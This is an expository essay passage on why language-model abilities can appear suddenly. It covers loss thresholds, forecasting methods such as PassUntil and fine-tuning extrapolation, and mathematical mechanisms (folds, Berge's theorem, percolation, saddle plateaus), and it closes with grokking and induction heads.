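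Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on continuous scores, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 sets of test questions against each model's loss instead of its size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

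On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token. These were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. For the two exam sets, Du and colleagues also plotted the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Both began to improve markedly at the same threshold, although the Brier score had already been falling slowly. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found a threshold on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they scored models by probability. Work published in 2026 found that the probability of the correct token can itself rise sharply.

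Du and colleagues also found that scores on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions, rose smoothly from the beginning. RACE has much the same format as MMLU and the same all-or-nothing marking, so the marking cannot be the whole reason for the plateau on MMLU. They suspected that the difference was due to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

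The change at a loss of 2.2 is a break in the trend rather than a jump, because scores climbed gradually as the loss fell below that threshold. It would surprise anyone who extrapolated from models with a higher loss, but someone who tested models at closely spaced points would see it begin.

### When only finished work counts

A second objection accepts the arithmetic but denies that the jump is an illusion. Snell and colleagues pointed out that in many practical and policy settings, the measure people care about is itself all-or-nothing. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right account. Knowing that 95% of a model's steps are correct reveals little about whether it can do such a job. Schaeffer and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they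 knew of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

Whether steady optimisation can produce a jump depends largely on where the pass mark comes from. If a tester chose it for convenience, the jump disappears under a smoother score. But when the task itself requires that pass mark, the jump in effective intelligence is as real as the jump in the speed of transatlantic travel when aeroplanes first had the range to cross.

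In many tasks, a single error doesn't ruin the result. A programmer can repair a program with one bug, so a model that gets most of a program right already saves work, and its usefulness grows gradually. Models can also correct their own errors. If a model makes an error on 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five, only 1% of its steps end up wrong. On the 20-step task, that raises its success rate from 36% to 82%. Self-correction therefore makes a single error less likely to cause failure, but learning to do it can itself produce a steep rise in success.

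### Measuring very small success rates

If a smooth improvement underlies a jump, measuring that improvement should let researchers predict the jump. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* while keeping the pass-or-fail score. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem until it passes once or twice, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts, and divides passes by attempts to get the success rate. One pass in 50,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

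Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that seemed unable to do a task succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size N. On most of the tasks they set out to predict, the rate followed the curve e^(−cN^(−a)), which has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. They fitted that curve, problem by problem, to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the largest model's success rate before training it.

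| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The best of these predictions is very close, but some of that may be luck. A simpler fit to average success rates was 9% too high for the first series on HumanEval, and on Emoji Movie it did better than the detailed fit. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next one, and no success rate reached 6%, so Hu and colleagues had predicted the low early part of the curve, well before the steep part. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small success rates it relies on.

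Hu and colleagues then tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts, and the rise accelerated as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models failed so consistently that even 100,000 attempts were too few to give a usable estimate of their success rate.

This acceleration is hard to explain if every jump comes from long chains of steps. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula but some improve faster than others, success on the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the slowest-improving step limits it. They suggested that a network may contain several circuits, each a group of units that performs the task in a different way. As models grow, a circuit that starts out worse but improves faster can take over from the others.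 A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better than the standard one, but extra adjustable numbers usually improve a fit, and Hu and colleagues described their test of the idea as superficial.

### Forecasting from smaller models

Snell and colleagues looked for advance warning in a different place. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of one particular task, and found that this made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. More examples moved the starting point further. They described each curve as flat until the loss falls to some value E and straight after that:

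score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score at chance level and A is the slope of the rise in score. Fine-tuning with different numbers of examples showed how E depended on that number. Extrapolating down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gave the loss at which a model should begin to show the ability without fine-tuning.

They tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The forecasts used only 3-billion-parameter models from the openly available OpenLLaMA series, which still scored at or near chance. They then used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to check where the abilities actually appeared. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss.

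The method could predict the start of an ability only a short way ahead, by a factor of 4.3 in training computation on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Even the largest of these is smaller than the roughly tenfold gap between the two largest PaLM models. Snell and colleagues contrasted the method with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached a thousandfold ahead. Those forecasts concerned abilities that smaller models already had to some degree, and it is much easier to predict how an ability will grow than when it will start.

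Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed at APPS, a set of hard programming problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. From the fine-tuned versions, they estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but Meta's series stopped at 70 billion. Loss differed by only about 0.15 between 70 and 325 billion parameters, so at that scale an error of 0.1 in loss would shift a forecast considerably.

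Fine-tuning requires examples of the ability in question. Developers have plenty for grammar and school mathematics, but far fewer for the dangerous abilities they would most like to foresee. Snell and colleagues also expected the method to work less well when a model must combine many skills, as it does when acting as an agent.

### How reliable the predictions are

Later work suggests that performance on individual tasks remains hard to forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. It adds that careful scoring reduces the irregularity but does not remove it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise reports that extrapolating to particular tasks remains difficult even with well-chosen scores. It replaces the fixed formula with a forecasting system that is given more information than computing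 power or loss alone.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the unreliability to the data used for training and for measuring loss, the choice of task, and the details of the experiment. Realistic changes to any of these can alter the shape of the relationship between loss and ability, so that a formula that fitted one set of models no longer fits the next. Scores on some tasks get worse as models grow, or rise and fall with no clear trend. Even when loss changes smoothly, it is little help in predicting these scores, because the problem lies in how loss relates to ability.

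That link seems to be strongest when the training data stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, research from 2025 found that models with equal loss had matching abilities even when they differed in size, architecture and how they split text into tokens, provided they had learned from the same data. Snell and colleagues had earlier compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text, measuring the loss of both on a third body of text. The second version began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, so a threshold measured on one would have wrongly predicted when the other would start to improve.

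## How a gradual cause can have a sudden effect

A simple mathematical objection seems to rule out Yudkowsky's claim. The ability of a brain or network depends continuously on its design, and the design changes continuously over time. A continuous function of a continuous function is continuous, so ability must change continuously too.

The theorem is correct, but it excludes only a mathematical discontinuity. Continuity puts no limit on steepness, and in a chain of causes the slopes multiply. If each of three links multiplies a change by ten, a change at the start is a thousand times as large by the end. The success rate on a 20-step task is a milder example. To exclude a jump in the practical sense, the objector would have to argue separately for an upper limit on the slopes.

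A logistic curve approaches a vertical step as its steepness, k, increases, but it stays smooth however large k is. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers families of models in which each model has a smooth curve, but the curves approach a step as the models grow. Knowing that a curve is continuous is then little help to a forecaster. Zhao proposes estimating how wide the transition is and how quickly it narrows with scale.

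A design may also change abruptly as conditions change gradually, contrary to what the objection assumes. The equilibrium it was in may disappear, and the design may then move to a distant one. Even when a process keeps one quantity smooth, such as fitness or loss, other properties of the design may change suddenly.

### When an equilibrium vanishes

Consider a quantity x that changes according to the rule

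dx/dt = r + x − x³

where r is some outside condition. This is gradient descent, with very small steps, on the loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 − rx. The optimiser never changes its rule, while r tilts the landscape on which it works. At r = 0 the landscape has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a ridge between them at 0. Whichever valley x starts in, it stays there.

If x starts in the left-hand valley and r rises slowly, the valley gets shallower and drifts to the right, and x drifts with it. Eventually the bottom of the valley meets the ridge and both disappear. This happens where the slope of r + x − x³ is zero, so 1 − 3x² = 0 and x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. Substituting this into r = x³ − x gives r = 0.385. Once r passes 0.385, x has no resting place nearby and runs all the way to the other valley, at about 1.15. Mathematicians call this a fold, or a saddle-node bifurcation.

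Lowering r back through 0.385 does not undo the change, because the right-hand valley remains until r reaches −0.385. At that point x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. When r is between −0.385 and 0.385, x depends on its history, which is known as hysteresis.

| r | x while r is rising | x while r is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
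| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Even so, x changes continuously. If r moves from 0.38 to 0.39 and stops there, x takes about 23 units of time to rise from −0.63 to −0.28, then fewer than three more to reach 0.9. A plot of x against time shows a long plateau followed by a quick, smooth climb, while a plot against r shows a near-vertical jump if r rises slowly enough for x to keep up.

If x stands for the design of a brain, the fold fits Yudkowsky's argument poorly, because the design itself jumps. His premise that the brain changed by small steps would still be true from one generation to the next, but not of the whole period compared with what came before.

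Watching x alone gives little warning, since it moves only from −1 to −0.63 before the leap. Disturbing x gives more warning, because after a small push it returns to its valley about ten times more slowly at r = 0.38 than at r = 0. The push needed to send it over the ridge also shrinks, from 1 to about 0.11. After the leap, the most informative test is to reverse the condition and see whether x goes back at the same point.

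### Folds in neural networks

Engineers often encourage a network to keep its weights small by adding a penalty to its loss, equal to a constant β times the sum of the squared weights. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) worked out what happens as β slowly changes. They used deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because their equations can be solved exactly.

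Their formula treats each pattern in the data separately under certain assumptions. In a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), a pattern of strength η contributes this to the loss, after some simplification and apart from a constant:

L(σ) = σ⁶ − 2ησ³ + 3βσ²

Here σ measures how strongly each layer carries the pattern, and σ³ measures how strongly the whole network does. With η = 1 and almost no penalty, the network learns the pattern at nearly full strength. As the penalty β rises, σ³ declines smoothly to 0.25. At β = 0.472, the valley vanishes and σ³ drops to zero.

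Lowering β again does not bring the pattern back, because σ = 0 remains a local minimum for every positive β and gradient descent without noise stays there. Random noise in training can push the network over the barrier, but Ladewig and colleagues expect this to happen rarely.

With one hidden layer instead of two, the learned strength is η − β until β reaches η, and zero beyond that. The curve has a trend break but no jump, and reversing the sweep restores the pattern. Whether a steady optimiser produces a jump can therefore depend on a single hidden layer.

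In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) had already found similar behaviour in ordinary, non-linear networks that recognise handwritten digits. They raised β in small increments and retrained the network at each one until it stopped improving. The error jumped at five main values of β, and at each the network lost its ability to recognise particular digits. The error curves of three networks with different starting weights coincided, and raising the learning rate tenfold did not move the jumps. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the result, because the continuous measure of error jumped as well.

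These experiments show that folds exist in networks, but they produced the folds by changing the penalty. The penalty usually stays fixed in ordinary training, so a sudden gain there, such as an escape from a plateau, needs a separate explanation.

Evidence of hysteresis in language models is thinner. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) describes a test using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. A setting also called β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Some models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and others for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Both groups finished at the same setting, but the first averaged +0.29 on logic and the second −0.12.

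With five runs of each kind, that difference was statistically significant on one test (p = 0.032) but not quite on another (p = 0.0625). The second group also trained for twice as long, which alone may explain the difference. A third group, trained for 400 steps at 0.01, would separate the effect of longer training from that of β's history. Even if the history of β matters, path dependence alone would not establish a jump, since nobody saw the score change suddenly at a particular setting.

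### When a different design becomes best

Fitness can rise smoothly while ability jumps. Suppose an animal can have a small brain or a large one. With the small brain it gathers s units of food, where s is the richness of its surroundings. With the large brain it gathers 3s units, but the brain uses 2 of them. The net payoff is s with the small brain and 3s − 2 with the large one, so the two are equal when s = 1.

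| Richness (s) | Net payoff, small brain | Net payoff, large brain | Best net payoff | Food gathered by the best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 or 3.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The best payoff has a bend at s = 1, where its slope changes from 1 to 3, but no jump. The food gathered triples at that point, and any other trait that differs between the two designs would also jump there, by the size of the difference. The best design changes suddenly even though the standard of success stays the same and the surroundings change gradually.

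The general result is the maximum theorem, which the French mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959. Let f(d, s) be the payoff of design d under condition s, and let V(s) be the highest payoff that any available design achieves:

V(s) = max f(d, s), taken over all available designs d

If f is continuous and the available designs form a closed and bounded set that is fixed or changes continuously with s, then V is continuous, but the best design may jump. If the best designs approach some design as conditions approach s, that design is also best at s, but others may tie with it. When there is a tie, the best design just below s can differ from the best design just above it, as happens at s = 1 in the example. If there is only one best design at every s, it changes continuously.

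V cannot jump. After a tiny change in s, the old best design, or one very close to it, is still available and performs almost as well, so V can't suddenly fall. The same reasoning applied to the reverse change shows that V can't suddenly rise.

That reasoning applies only to the quantity being optimised. Even if fitness or loss changes smoothly, intelligence or a model's abilities may not. If a switch of design caused a jump in ability, the fitness or loss curve will usually bend at the same point, where the old and new designs score almost equally. In noisy data, a bend is much harder to spot than a jump.

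*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) proves that a gradual change in a setting can cause a sudden change in a neural network's best weights. In any network with a finite number of layers, the lowest achievable loss changes continuously with a setting such as the weight penalty. But in linear networks with two or more hidden layers, there is a penalty value at which the slope of that lowest loss changes abruptly and the best network's weights jump from zero to a nonzero size. In the paper's experiments, a network with two hidden layers made this jump at a penalty of about 0.15. A network with one hidden layer began to learn at about 0.45 without a jump, and plain linear regression had no transition.

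### Whether a local optimiser makes the switch

Berge's theorem concerns the best available design, but natural selection and gradient descent proceed only by small changes to the current one. Whether they switch at s = 1 depends on the designs between the old one and the new one.

Let b be brain size, running from 0 for the small brain to 1 for the large one, with the net payoff

s + 2(s − 1)b − a·b(1 − b)

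This gives the same two payoffs as before at b = 0 and b = 1. The constant a determines how poorly intermediate sizes do, and an animal with b = 0.5 gets a/4 less than the average of the two extremes.

| a | Intermediate brains | Best size as s rises | Size reached by small steps from b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Better than the average of the extremes | Grows steadily between s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 | The same |
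| 0 | Equal to the average | Jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 1 | Starts growing once s passes 1, and continues to 1 |
| 1 | Worse than the average | Jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 1 | Stays at 0 until s = 1.5, then grows to 1 |

With a = −1 there is no sudden change, even though the two extreme designs are as far apart as in the other cases. With a = 1 the switch comes late, because the first small increase in brain size lowers the net payoff until s passes 1.5. By then the large brain has a net payoff of 2.5 against 1.5 for the small one, so fitness jumps along with brain size. This is consistent with Berge's theorem, which guarantees continuity only for the best payoff available, because small steps had not been finding that payoff.

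The late switch is another fold. If s falls again, the large brain persists until s drops below 0.5, so the system also has hysteresis. The larger a is, the later the switch comes. With a = 10, small steps bring no advantage until s = 6, and the surroundings may never become that rich. This is another form of Yudkowsky's point about the missing gear, that selection can't reach a better design through intermediates that do worse.

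Networks also switch solutions late. In the example with η = 1, losing the pattern becomes the better option at β = 0.397, but the trained network keeps it until 0.472. Ersoy and colleagues noted that real networks typically switch at a higher penalty than the one where the two solutions have equal loss. The delay occurs because gradient-based training gets trapped in a local minimum, where the loss isn't the lowest achievable. Ziyin and Ueda gave the same reason for the jumps in loss that engineers see in practice.

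An abrupt improvement in fitness or loss is therefore evidence that the optimiser had been stuck. If only the rate of improvement in fitness or loss changes while some ability jumps, the optimiser more likely switched promptly between equally good designs. As with the fold, this switch still requires the design to change a great deal in a short time, which an observer could see by examining brains or weights at closely spaced intervals.

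### When the pieces connect

A third mechanism requires no sudden change in the design. It can be seen in a large set of points as links are added between random pairs at a steady rate. A cluster is a set of points that can all be reached from one another by following links. When there are few links, every cluster is tiny. Beyond a certain density of links, one cluster contains a substantial share of all the points. Percolation theory studies such transitions.

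Let c be the average number of links per point, and S the share of points in the largest cluster. A point lies outside that cluster if none of its links leads into it. It has on average cS links to points in the cluster, and the chance of having none is exp(−cS), so 1 − S = exp(−cS), or

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. When c is greater than 1, there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the largest cluster.

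| Average links per point (c) | 0.9 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the largest cluster (S) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Strictly, this steep onset is a trend break, because S rises from zero without skipping any values. Just above the threshold, S is about 2(c − 1), so its slope changes from 0 to 2. Coarse sampling can still make the onset look like a jump. Among a million points, 450,000 links (c = 0.9) give a largest cluster of one or two thousand points, while 550,000 links (c = 1.1) give one of about 176,000. With 22% more links, the largest cluster is roughly a hundred times bigger.

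Of the three mechanisms, this one matches Yudkowsky's premises most closely. The links accumulate steadily and the design changes one link at a time, but the share of the whole that any one part can reach rises suddenly. However, the mechanism gives little support to the idea of a single missing gear. Even near the threshold, the largest clusters among a million points hold only around 10,000 each. The steep rise therefore takes many links, since even the most helpful one adds only about 1% of all the points to the largest cluster.

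Someone who could see the clusters would also get a warning. Below the threshold, a randomly chosen point belongs on average to a cluster of 1/(1 − c) points: 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. A test that only succeeds when two distant points are connected would show almost none of this growth. The same formula applies to a feedback loop in which each improvement causes c others.

### Percolation as a model of emergence

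*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain how a small language model learns which words belong together. Its invented language has 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Only 15% of the possible entity-property pairs within a class could appear in the training sentences. A network that had learned the classes could accept the other pairs too. If the training sentences describe both lawyers and men as tall, and also describe men as stoic, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "stoic" even if no sentence pairs them.

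The network learned in stages. It produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy at combining subjects, verbs and objects that go together went from almost zero to almost perfect. Matching entities to descriptions took much longer. Accuracy on this task stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, then rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training, to 30% or 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculated that memorising pairs could not have taken it past about 20%, so the network must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

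They proposed that this climb begins when the links between entities and properties percolate. For E entities and K properties with random links, the threshold is roughly √(E × K) links. In a class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. If the network acquires links at a steady rate, the number of training steps before the climb should be proportional to √K, so quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of steps.

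Accuracy at matching descriptions followed that rule as the number of properties varied. This is better evidence than the shape of one curve, because the theory predicted how the onset would move. It did not predict the step at which the onset would occur, which also depends on how often a network must be trained on a pair before it retains the link. The theory also does not cover the sharpest change in the experiment, at about 1,000 steps. The transition it does cover was a change of slope, as expected from percolation.

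Lubana and colleagues argue that a sudden gain should be called "emergence" only if several tasks improve together and the network acquires some general structure at the same time. Researchers can check for these signs as well as for a steep curve. In their experiment, the network got better at putting scrambled sentences in order and at writing sentences around given words soon after each of the later stages began. If only one test had changed, a quirk of that test would have been a more likely explanation.

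The model did less well on the scrambled sentences themselves. When those sentences described an entity's properties, the onset moved in proportion to K^1.5 instead of √K, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. Doubling the number of entities raised that exponent to nearly 2, while the exponent for matching descriptions stayed at 0.5. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this, but suspected that the network also had to learn a procedure for reordering words, which took longer in a more complicated language. If so, a forecaster who knew exactly when the underlying knowledge would connect could still predict only that the new skill would appear some time later.

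## Sudden learning in neural networks

Networks can also learn suddenly in ordinary training, when only the weights change. In the simplest networks that do so, one can calculate how long the sudden learning takes.

### A network simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the learning curve of a deep linear network with one hidden layer. Each pattern the network learns links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. With uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, the patterns don't interfere with one another, so each has its own learning curve.

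Let a measure how strongly the weights leading into the hidden layer carry a pattern, and b how strongly the weights leading out of it do. The whole network then carries the pattern with strength u = ab. If the pattern has strength s in the data, the error is proportional to (s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

where one unit of time is 1/η training steps and η is the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² = b² = u. The product rule then gives

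du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation of a logistic curve that levels off at s, with a steepness of k = 2s. The time it takes to go from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (1/2s) × ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

Saxe and his colleagues used a starting strength of one millionth in one simulation. With that starting strength and s = 1, the network takes about 5.8 units of time to learn the first 10% of the pattern, and only 2.2 more to get from 10% to 90%.

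| Time | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the pattern (u) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Error, as a share of the original | 100% | 99.98% | 98% | 81% | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |

The plateau arises because each layer's weights change in proportion to the strength of the other layer. When both strengths are near zero, adjusting either one hardly affects the output, so gradient descent adjusts both very slowly. A network without a hidden layer has a single strength w, which follows dw/dt = 1 − w. In that network, w reaches 10% of its final value after 0.1 units of time and takes another 2.2 units to reach 90%, exactly as long as the same climb takes in the network with a hidden layer. The hidden layer therefore adds a long wait before the climb without making the climb faster, and the climb looks sudden by comparison.

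A smaller start lengthens the wait without changing the climb. If u starts at a millionth of a millionth, it takes 12.7 units to reach 10%, and then the same 2.2 to reach 90%. Another hidden layer has a much larger effect. For two hidden layers, the general equation that Saxe and his colleagues derived becomes

du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u)

From a start of one millionth, u now takes about 98 units to reach 10%, then about two more to reach 90%. On a plot of the whole run, the climb from 10% to 90% would look almost vertical. A network that starts with the pattern at a noticeable strength has almost no plateau, so Saxe and his colleagues recommended large starting strengths for fast training.

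A fixed optimisation rule can produce a plateau followed by a steep climb if the design it acts on responds weakly at first and strongly later. With one hidden layer and s = 1, each layer's strength changes at a rate of a(1 − a²), which rises from 0.001 at the start to a peak of 0.385. The weights move almost 400 times as fast at the peak, although the learning rate never changes. One could object that this makes the optimisation pressure unsteady, but nothing outside the network causes the acceleration.

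In simulations, the formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights and for a non-linear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the result for the non-linear network probably depended on the task, and that the formula should become less accurate as a network's behaviour becomes less linear.

### From one plateau to the next

Most data contain many patterns, and a network learns the strong ones first because the time it takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, s. If the patterns differ enough in strength, the loss falls in steps, with a flat stretch before each drop.

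The flat stretches lie near saddle points, where the loss has no slope but falls away in at least one direction, as at the top of a mountain pass. Gradient descent moves slowly there, while a tiny displacement in the downhill direction grows until the network leaves. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the wait near each saddle in these networks grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the size of the starting weights, while the passage to the next saddle takes a roughly fixed time. In deeper networks, the first wait grows much faster, as a power of 1/ρ, according to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026). This accounts for the difference between 5.8 and 98 units in the examples above.

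Large networks are harder to analyse. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that mathematicians have proved this stop-and-go behaviour for linear networks and for some two-layer non-linear ones trained on particular data, but not for the whole training of deeper networks. Training noise could also shorten the plateaus by helping a network leave a saddle. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that networks can still spend most of their training time near saddles.

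### A task with no partial credit

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task on which a network that has found only some of the relevant inputs does no better than guessing. The network is given a random string of n bits. The correct answer depends on whether the number of 1s in k particular positions is odd or even, and the network isn't told which positions matter. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that used two of the right positions and one wrong one would still be correct only half the time.

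The researchers trained several kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions. For every combination of the 15 main network designs and these task sizes, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy at some learning rate. For most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. For two designs, it fell in a roughly straight line from the start, so the shape of the error curve did not depend on the task alone.

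Barak and his colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that the network searches at random during the plateau until it happens to find the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended heavily on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw. Making the network wider also brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search should speed up in proportion to the number of guesses it can make at once.

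The network instead learns slowly throughout the plateau. Even at the start, the slope of the loss is slightly different for weights on relevant bits than for weights on irrelevant ones. In the simplest case, with n bits of which k are relevant, the difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), or about a fiftieth for 50 bits and three relevant ones, ignoring constant factors. Each training step adds a little of this difference to the weights, until the relevant ones dominate. Barak and colleagues measured how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau, in a way that distinguished real learning from training on random answers.

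They also proved that, when three or more bits are relevant, gradient descent on an idealised network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of the time before it succeeds. That share of the time approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a different kind of delay. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock wraps around at 12. The network received half of all possible division problems with their answers and had to work out the rest. Each number appeared as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

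Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all the training problems correctly. On problems outside the training set, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step one million. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking".

The plot has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes the rise look steeper than it was. On a linear axis, the flat stretch would take up about the first tenth of the run, and the improvement would spread over much of the rest. In this example, the delay is more remarkable than the speed of the improvement. The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On another task, when the network had between 25% and 30% of the examples, removing one percentage point of the examples raised the typical training time by 40% to 50%.

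In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out what such a network was learning. They trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used all of the training pairs and the same penalty on large weights. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps.

The finished network treats each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn returns to the start, just as sums return to 0 at 113. The network uses five such circles, each divided into 113 equal steps. Increasing a number by 1 moves its point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, depending on the circle. A wrong answer may score nearly as high as the correct one on one circle, but it scores lower on the others, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

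Nanda and his colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the part that belonged to any one of the five circles made the results much worse. Keeping only the parts that the circles account for reduced the loss by 70%.

Knowing the circuit allowed them to look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well the network did using only the five circles, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Training turned out to have three phases:

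| Training steps | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circles took shape alongside the memorised answers | High and flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The weight penalty cleared away the memorised answers | Fell suddenly |

So the circuit formed well before the visible improvement. The sudden improvement came when the network lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with its output on unseen pairs. The penalty led to this change because the circuit could fit the same training pairs with smaller weights.

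This explanation may not cover every case. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without a weight penalty or some similar restraint, yet Power and colleagues used no weight penalty in their million-step run. Other features of training might have restrained the weights in that run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists several rival theories. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed grokking to a mismatch between how the loss on training examples and the loss on unseen examples depend on the overall size of the weights. Guided by that idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks, so grokking depends heavily on how researchers set up the training.

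Learning can still be sudden without the delay. When Nanda and his colleagues supplied enough examples, the losses on training and unseen pairs fell sharply together. Researchers call a sudden fall in training loss "abrupt learning" to distinguish it from grokking, in which the training loss is already low when performance on unseen examples improves. The networks of Saxe and his colleagues learned abruptly, as did most of those trained by Barak and his colleagues, which received fresh examples at every step and had nothing to memorise. Barak and his colleagues saw grokking only when they reused a limited set of examples.

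Abrupt learning and grokking require different kinds of monitoring. An engineer who watches only the training loss will see abrupt learning as it happens but will miss grokking, because the loss has already levelled off when grokking occurs.

### Induction heads

Sudden changes also occur in language models trained on ordinary text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models of many sizes, this difference was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by five billion, and stayed there. A difference of 0.15 means the model typically gives the correct token a 16% higher probability at the 500th position than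 at the 50th, and a difference of 0.4 means 49%.

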